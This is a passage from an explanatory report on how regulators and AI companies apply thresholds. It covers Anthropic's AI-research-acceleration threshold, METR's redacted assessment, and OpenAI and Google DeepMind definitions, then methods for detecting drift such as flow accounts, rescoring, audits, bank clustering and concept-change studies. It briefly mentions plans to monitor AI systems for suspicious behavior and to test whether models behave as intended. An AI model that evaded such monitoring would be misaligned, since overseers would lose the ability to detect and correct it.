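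Companies have a good reason to count expectations. A benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have built the better models, so a company that waited for proof could be well past the danger point before it acted. METR calls the threshold an early warning.

But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic did not let METR publish them. Without a time limit, the word "expect" could also apply to any company that believes AI will one day double its pace. Anthropic might have met the threshold years ago on that reading, so it must have had a nearer date in mind.

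A forecast can be enough to meet a threshold under Anthropic's policy, but not under the code of practice. The code requires a company that expects to reach a tier next year to say so and prepare, but the company's models stay in their present tier until one of them reaches the new one.

### What follows from crossing it

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training models. The company plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

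This partly reflects Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which dropped earlier commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. A company may find it easier to admit that it has crossed a threshold when the admission requires less of it afterward. If so, a looser policy could lead companies to report their findings more candidly but do less about them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

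OpenAI has worried about the same feedback loop since at least 2023. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the company's framework from that year, in which OpenAI warned that a burst of progress "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react." OpenAI's April 2025 framework set two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also had two, one for accelerating AI research and one for automating it.

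A lab that doubled its pace of progress, mostly thanks to AI, would get different results under these definitions.

| Company and level | Test | Result of a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | The company observes or expects a doubling, with a substantial part due to automation | Met, if the trend seems likely to continue |
| OpenAI High, 2025 | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Probably met |
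| OpenAI Critical, 2025 | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Not met by the doubling alone |
| Google DeepMind acceleration, 2025 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Probably met |
| Google DeepMind automation, 2025 | The model can replace any Google team working on better AI, at similar cost | Not met by the doubling alone |

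OpenAI's speed test for the Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration, compared with Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI's test and Google DeepMind's acceleration test both measure speedups that have already happened, so a forecast cannot satisfy either one. But a model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level by being a superhuman AI researcher, even before progress has sped up.

The words "substantially faster" leave Google DeepMind the most room for interpretation. The company could treat a 50% increase as substantial or require a tripling. Anthropic's factor of 2 is a specific number, but the company still has to choose a baseline, a measure of progress and a way to separate AI's contribution from other causes. The range of METR's estimates shows that those choices can determine whether the result crosses the threshold.

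### Models that a company cannot clear

Companies also have to decide what to do when their tests are inconclusive. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Its threshold for weapons of mass destruction was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make them. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, though it had not established that it had. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modeling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

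That July, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

In these cases the companies resolved doubt in favor of caution, much as the FBI once resolved doubt in favor of investigating people. Here the burden of extra safeguards fell mainly on the companies and their users. Anthropic was less cautious about its research threshold in August 2026. It had earlier listed one model because it could not rule out a danger, but this time it reported that it had not passed a factor of 2, while privately thinking it plausible that it had. The research threshold belonged to a later version of the policy, and a possible doubling may have seemed less urgent than a possible weapon, but Anthropic had similar doubts in both cases.

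The release of Claude Opus 4 also drew attention to a promise missing from Anthropic's policy. In September 2023 the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force at the release no longer included this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, though not the detailed warning tests it had once promised. The company's main version history did not highlight the deletion, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

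Outsiders can find a change to a policy's text by comparing two documents, as they can with the commitments to pause that Anthropic dropped in 2026. The decisions on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and the research threshold in November 2026 changed how the company applied its text. Outsiders could not have found those changes by comparing documents, and learned of them only because Anthropic announced them. The announcement about the research threshold was easy to miss, since Zinner found only the sentence in a filing for investors and no separate statement in the company's newsroom.

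### Knowledge and self-interest

Companies have evidence that nobody else has. Anthropic's unreleased models were important to METR's finding, and Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump. A regulator that relied on published scores might have missed the acceleration. Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic went from "not designated" to "met" in 15 days, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has not changed since negotiators agreed on it in 2023.

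The companies also have a great deal to gain or lose from the answer. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would fall behind its rivals if it did not succeed. Admitting that this is happening could bring stricter regulation or require the company to spend more on security. But investors may welcome faster progress, and a company that hides a known risk from them can face lawsuits. These incentives may help explain why Anthropic made its clearest statement about the threshold in a securities filing.

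Outside review helps only as far as the company allows. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Anthropic did invite METR in, and METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and remove confidential information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for such work, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models.

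Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would increase the danger by showing other companies how to go faster. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons could be sincere, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material each one covers.

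The roadmap argument justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from regulators who can keep it confidential. The AI Office can already demand confidential information about models on the EU market, although it is less clear how far its powers extend to models that a company uses only internally. California receives reports on the risks from internal use, but the company prepares them. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the acceleration.

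## How change in a listed class is measured

Even someone with all of an agency's files could struggle to tell whether its list grew because the agency interpreted the threshold differently, had a larger pool of candidates or removed entries more slowly. There are several ways to separate these causes. Many are borrowed from fields such as banking and psychology, and all can mislead.

### Additions, removals and the pool

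The simplest method is a flow account, which works like a bank statement:

List at the end of the year = list at the start + additions − removals

A list can grow for reasons unrelated to how officials judge new cases. Suppose an agency adds 100 names a year and removes 5% of the names already on its list. The list stops growing at 2,000 names, because 5% of 2,000 is 100. If staff cuts then halve the removal rate, the list grows toward 4,000, even though officials are adding names at the same pace and using the same test. It would take about 27 years to reach 3,000, so a list can still be growing decades after the decision that caused the growth.

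Flow accounts can also show whether published figures are consistent. CERCLA, the law under which EPA lists hazardous substances, also requires a National Priorities List of the most serious waste sites. That list had over 1,200 sites in November 1990, according to EPA's *The Revised Hazard Ranking System* (1990). EPA's *Regulatory Context of the HRS* reports that the agency has added an average of 17 a year since 1991. Over 31 years that makes about 530 more, for a total of roughly 1,730. This agrees with the count by the Public Interest Network (2022), an advocacy group, of more than 1,700 sites ever added. EPA had deleted fewer than a quarter of them, which explains why the list remained large even though additions slowed.

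In 1990 EPA expected to add about 100 sites a year. The flow account shows that it added far fewer, but not why. EPA may have already found most of the worst sites, had less money or become more selective.

The measured change also depends on what counts as an addition. In February 1990, EPA (1990) gave 71 proposed sites final status and dropped one other proposal. The final list grew by 71, to 1,081 sites, but the combined number of proposed and final sites fell by one, to 1,218.

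A flow account leaves out the candidates that an agency considered and did not list. Including them makes it possible to split growth into a pool effect and a listing-rate effect. The length of a list equals the size of the pool multiplied by the share of the pool that officials list, so:

Growth = (change in pool × average listing rate) + (change in listing rate × average pool)

Suppose the pool grows from 1,000 to 2,000 and the share listed rises from 10% to 15%. The list then grows from 100 to 300 entries. The pool effect is the growth in the pool times the average share (1,000 × 12.5%), or 125 entries. The rate effect is the rise in the share times the average pool (5% × 1,500), or 75 entries. Together they account for all 200 additional entries.

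The larger pool alone would have added 100 entries, and the higher rate alone would have added 50. The other 50 appear only because both changed. By convention, the formula uses averages, which divide these 50 equally between the pool and the rate.

The rate can rise even if officials judge every kind of case as before, so the 75 may not result from a looser reading. In the table below, officials always list 55% of candidates with strong evidence against them and 5% of those with weak evidence.

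| Evidence | Pool before | Listed before | Pool after | Listed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 55 | 400 | 220 |
| Weak | 900 | 45 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 300 |

The overall rate rises from 10% to 15% only because strong cases now make up a fifth of the pool instead of a tenth. Slower removal can also raise the rate, because old entries stay in the count longer.

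In bank regulation, for example, the Durbin Amendment's $10 billion threshold applied to about 80 institutions when Congress enacted it and now applies to roughly 130, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank. The total number of American banks has fallen since enactment, so under the formula, all of the growth would count as a higher listing rate. That rate rose because inflation and ordinary growth moved more banks over the threshold, not because agencies reinterpreted it.

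Conversely, the listing rate can stay steady while the standard loosens. If candidates become less dangerous and officials keep listing 10% of them, the officials are accepting weaker cases.

Some lists have no obvious pool. The pool for a terrorist watchlist could be everyone in the world, everyone an agency has investigated, or everyone an agency has nominated. If a researcher uses nominations and agencies have relaxed their standards for nominating people, that change in how they read the threshold will look like a larger pool.

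### Judging the same cases again

A more direct test is to ask today's officials to decide old cases afresh. Because the cases are the same, a change in the pool of cases cannot explain a different result. The researcher should remove the dates and original decisions and mix the old files with recent ones, so that officials do not know which cases are part of the test.

The sample needs both cases that officials originally listed and cases they rejected. Suppose the original officials listed 10% of the pool, and today's officials list 95 of 100 sampled cases from the listed group and 20 of 100 from the rejected group. Today's officials would then list 27.5% of the old pool (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 20%), nearly three times the original share. A study of the listed cases alone would miss this growth and suggest that the standard had become slightly stricter.

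Hindsight can distort the result. A reviewer who reads a 2008 application for a metal hip implant probably knows that many such implants later failed, and may demand evidence that seemed unnecessary at the time. Old files can also be incomplete. If the first official relied on a phone call that nobody wrote down, a reviewer applying the same standard could reach a different decision.

Officials also disagree with one another, so researchers need to know how much two of them would differ on the same day before they attribute a difference to the passage of time. Simple agreement rates are misleading when listing is rare. Suppose two officials each list 10 of the same 100 people and agree on 90 of the 100. That sounds impressive, but they agree on listing only 5 people, while each lists 5 others whom the colleague would leave off. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement that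 would happen by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two officials who each listed 10% at random would agree 82% of the time, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

When officials often disagree about the same case, a person's chance of being listed depends heavily on which official reviews it. Scope drift can occur even when officials agree, because those who train together and follow the same manual can all change their standard in the same way.

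### Audits and hit rates

Auditors usually take a sample of entries from the list and check whether each still meets the test. This works well for finding old entries that nobody has reviewed, as the Justice Department's Inspector General did with the terrorist watchlist. It misses people whom officials should have listed but did not, unless the auditors also examine cases outside the list. The result also depends on how the auditors read the threshold. If they read it more strictly than the agency does, they will find errors that the agency does not recognize as errors. If they accept the agency's current manual, they can miss scope drift completely. Error counts may also treat a wrong birth date and a baseless accusation alike, as one faulty record each.

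A hit rate is the share of listed or investigated cases that turn out to be what officials suspected. Of these measures, it comes closest to measuring whether the list identifies danger, but an average hit rate is weak evidence about the cases that officials nearly left off the list.

Suppose an agency lists 100 people, 50 of whom are dangerous. It then lowers its threshold and adds another 100 people, 5 of whom are dangerous. The share of listed people who are dangerous falls from 50% to 27.5%, which may still seem respectable, but 95 of the 100 people added are harmless. Anyone deciding whether to keep the lower threshold needs to know the share among the people added.

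Averages can also make fair treatment look unfair. Suppose officials list anyone with at least a 20% chance of being dangerous. In one group, half of the listed people have a 20% chance and half have an 80% chance, so the hit rate is 50%. In another group, every listed person has a 25% chance, so the hit rate is 25%. An observer might conclude that officials accept weaker evidence against the second group, although they use the same threshold for both. Economists who study police searches call this the problem of inframarginality.

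Comparing reviewers is one way to estimate the marginal rate. If an agency assigns files at random, a strict reviewer and a lenient one will receive similar cases. Say each handles 1,000 files. The strict reviewer lists 100 people, 50 of them dangerous, and the lenient one lists 150, of whom 55 are dangerous. The lenient reviewer lists 50 more people but only 5 more who are dangerous, so the marginal rate is about 10%, even though the lenient reviewer's average is 37%. Grading the evidence at the start of each case, as GAO did in its audit of FBI investigations, also helps separate weak cases from strong ones.

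Any hit rate depends on officials learning how cases turn out. They watch listed people more closely, so they are more likely to discover wrongdoing by someone on the list than by an equally dangerous person who is not on it.

### Clustering just below a threshold

Numerical thresholds allow another test. If a rule becomes expensive to comply with at a certain size, some companies will stay just under that size, so an unusually large number will gather there. *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, looks for this pattern around the bank-size limits in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It divides the number of banks up to 20% below each limit by the number up to 20% above it.

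| Assets | Limit under the 2010 act? | Ratio, 2003 to 2006 | Ratio, 2015 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Yes | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| $25 billion | No | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| $50 billion | Yes | 1.6 | 2.4 |

A ratio somewhat above 1 is normal because there are more small banks than large ones, but the ratio rose at the two limits and not at $25 billion, which the economists included as a placebo. The average number of banks just below $10 billion went from 10.5 to 22.6, while the number just above it barely changed. The evidence at $50 billion is weaker because it is based on about five banks at a time.

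Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the size of the cluster to estimate what the rules cost. A bank gives up profit by staying small, so it will do so only if complying would cost more. Their estimate for a bank with $50 billion in assets was about $4.2 million a year, or 0.52% of its profits, which was well below banks' own estimates. They found no similar clusters at $20 billion or $40 billion, or at either limit before 2010.

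From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion limit for large banks with a series of higher ones, including $100 billion and $250 billion, which provided a further test. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found less clustering at $50 billion afterward, a clear cluster below $100 billion and a fainter one below $250 billion. This shift is hard to explain unless the limits caused the clusters. Banks still grew past the new limits. Four crossed $100 billion in the years before the change and five in the years after it, but these numbers are too small to show much about how often banks cross.

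The test can exaggerate avoidance. A bank that decides to grow past a limit may buy another bank and end up well above it, which leaves fewer banks just over the limit. Hou and Warusawitharana also cite a study that reached a different conclusion about the $10 billion limit on debit card fees. It found that banks subject to the limit had not strategically avoided it but had passed the cost on to customers through other fees.

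Companies can also avoid a threshold without changing size. The International Center for Law & Economics describes financial technology companies that offer debit cards through partner banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so that the fee cap does not apply. Their business can grow very large without bringing any bank closer to the threshold.

Clustering just below a limit is evidence of how regulated companies behave, as when chip designers aim just under an export threshold. It does not show that officials changed how they interpret the limit. Where officials assign the scores, a cluster just above the limit would be more suspicious, because they could be raising scores to get cases onto the list.

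### A cutoff chosen for the length of the list

EPA scores waste sites from 0 to 100, and a site needs at least 28.50 to qualify for the National Priorities List on its score. EPA chose this cutoff to produce a list of a certain length, not to mark a level of danger that scientists had found. CERCLA called for at least 400 sites. In 1982, according to the National Academies' *EPA's Priority Setting*, EPA had scored about 700 sites and set the cutoff so that at least 400 would qualify. The first list, published in 1983, had 406 sites, according to CLU-IN's *CERCLA, the NCP, HRS and the NPL*.

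EPA described 28.50 as a "management tool" and said it had never meant the cutoff to separate risky sites from safe ones. A higher score is supposed to indicate more danger relative to other sites. But if the first 700 sites had been twice as contaminated, the same method would have produced a higher cutoff and a list of about the same length, so the list's initial length doesn't measure how many American sites were dangerous.

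After 1982 the cutoff stayed fixed while the scoring system changed. Since a major revision in 1990, EPA has scored each site on four routes by which people or wildlife could come into contact with the waste: groundwater, surface water, soil and air. It combines the four scores as follows:

Site score = √[(groundwater² + surface water² + soil² + air²) ÷ 4]

Squaring the scores gives extra weight to the worst route. A site that scores 57 for groundwater and zero for everything else gets exactly 28.50, whereas a simple average would give it 14.25. EPA added the soil route in 1990. Under the same formula with only the other three routes, a groundwater score of about 49 would have been enough. Adding a route can therefore make an unchanged threshold of 28.50 harder to reach for a site with one serious problem and easier to reach for a site with contaminated soil.

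The revision also covered cancer and other long-term harm, whereas the old system had considered only acute poisoning. EPA scored 110 sites again under the new system and used three methods to find the new equivalent of the old 28.50 cutoff: the score that correlated best with it, the score that the same percentage of sites would reach, and the score that matched the same level of risk. EPA decided that the results did not give enough reason to change the cutoff.

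EPA did not have to rescore sites already on the list, and it chose not to systematically rescore those that had scored below the cutoff. The list thus came to include sites that had passed one or the other of two tests with the same cutoff, so comparing their scores over time would be a mistake.

Listing rates are also difficult to compare. More than half of the first 700 scored sites made the list, but EPA now reports that only about 4% of sites that complete its assessment process are proposed or listed. The 4% comes from a much broader pool, because EPA scores a site only after earlier checks have eliminated many others. The difference between the two rates therefore does not mean that EPA became more than ten times as strict.

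A few sites also qualify regardless of their score. Each state can nominate one top-priority site, and about two-thirds had done so by 1992. Five more sites had been proposed because of government health advisories. An auditor who assumed that every listed site needs 28.50 points would wrongly count some of these as errors.

### When dangerous cases become rare

Most of these methods detect a change in judgment without explaining it. One possible explanation comes from a psychology paper, *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), which found that people may widen a category when clear examples of it become rare.

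In the first of seven studies, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The colors ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For the other, that share was half for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by the 351st and stayed there. By the end, students in the second group called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments hardly changed.

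The researchers then tried to prevent the effect by telling students that blue dots would become less common. In another study, they asked some students to stay consistent and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. The students still widened the category, although the estimated effect was smaller with the bonus. A sudden drop in blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common, students narrowed the category.

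Two further studies used judgments closer to those that agencies make. In one, 48 students saw 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. The images came from a scale of 60 faces, which the researchers made by blending a very threatening face into a harmless one. When threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, students called more of the ambiguous faces threatening.

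In the other, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Several hundred people recruited online had rated the 381 proposals that the researchers wrote. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. For some students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals near the end than near the beginning, while students who kept seeing the original mix did not.

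An agency that reduces a danger might behave in the same way. As obvious cases became rarer, officials would start to treat borderline ones as serious and conclude that the problem was as bad as ever. Their list might stay the same length while the people on it became less dangerous. A flow account would show nothing unusual, but judging old cases again could reveal the change.

Later research has made the finding look less universal. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor review studies in which people widened their idea of an overweight body when judging women but not men. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Levari that supports the idea that people judge each item partly by its rank among those they have seen recently, so a purplish dot looks bluer when most of the others are purple. When Levari also made the rare category more extreme, so that ambiguous items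 kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared. An agency that sees fewer cases might therefore not widen its category much if it still sees an occasional very serious one.

A long line of research has also found the opposite, that people searching for rare things, such as tumors on scans, tend to miss them more often than common ones. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* reports two experiments in which this happened even when the rare objects were threatening. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people identify cancerous blood cells, explains that whether people miss rare cases or widen the category can depend on whether they learn after each decision if they were right. Officials who list people or products often wait years for that information or never get it, so their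 situation is closer to the one in which people widen a category. But that is an inference, since the original participants were students in a laboratory, with no manuals, supervisors or appeals.

The original studies were also small, and their consistency is more reassuring than the size of any one sample. Researchers have nominated the paper on a replication platform so that the studies can be repeated in new laboratories, and FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* invites collaborators there.

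Levari's effect is one possible cause of "concept creep", a term that the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016. Haslam was describing how psychologists, and then the public, came to apply words such as trauma, bullying and addiction to milder cases and also to new kinds of case. This change happens over decades and can have many causes, including deliberate campaigns and better knowledge. The effect that Levari and colleagues studied occurs within a single person in less than an hour. Their experiments involved only milder cases of the same thing, so they cannot explain an agency's decision to add a new kind of case, such as damage to property in a definition of terrorism.

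### Comparing texts and coding decisions

When an agency publishes successive editions of its guidance, software can mark every word that changed. These edits are the most direct evidence of a change in the agency's stated interpretation, but someone still has to decide which ones matter. Replacing "may" with "must" in one sentence can affect more cases than adding ten pages of examples. With some edits, the agency is only recording what staff already did, so the change in practice may predate the new edition. Comparing texts also misses cases like Anthropic's research threshold, where the answer changed under the same wording.

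Individual decisions are better evidence of practice, but there can be tens of thousands of them. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to code them, a task that used to require teams of law students. The researchers write questions, such as which test the official applied and what evidence the official relied on, and the model answers them for each decision. To estimate how often the model is wrong, lawyers answer the same questions for a random sample of decisions without seeing the model's answers.

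Even a small error rate can distort a trend, particularly for something rare. Suppose officials applied a loose version of a test in 10% of decisions, and the model correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The measured share would be 13.5% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5%).

Now suppose the researcher switches to a newer model for the latest decisions, and it wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The reported share rises to 18%. Only the model has changed, but it looks as if officials have become looser by a third. This is a practical risk because AI companies regularly replace and retire their models. A newer model can be better at most tasks and still interpret a particular question differently.

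If the error rates are known, the researcher can correct for them:

True share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the older model this gives (13.5% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), and for the newer one (18% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%). Both come to 10%. The correction works only if lawyers have checked a sample from every period, since a model may make more mistakes with old decisions that are scanned or use unfamiliar terms.

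Running a single model on all the decisions, old and new, is safer. Researchers can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights and record the exact questions and settings. When they have to change models, they can run the old and new models on the same decisions to see how much the answers differ.

Automated coders may also have different biases from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on examples from two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. In a test with few examples of the rare category, the network recognized only 61% of them but almost all of the common ones. It narrowed the rare category, whereas Levari's students widened theirs. A large language model works differently and might do neither, but the experiment is a reason to check its answers on rare cases separately.

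The lawyers who check the model also need to be checked, because their standard may shift if they read decisions in date order and clear examples become rarer. Shuffling the decisions and giving each lawyer some of them twice would help detect this.
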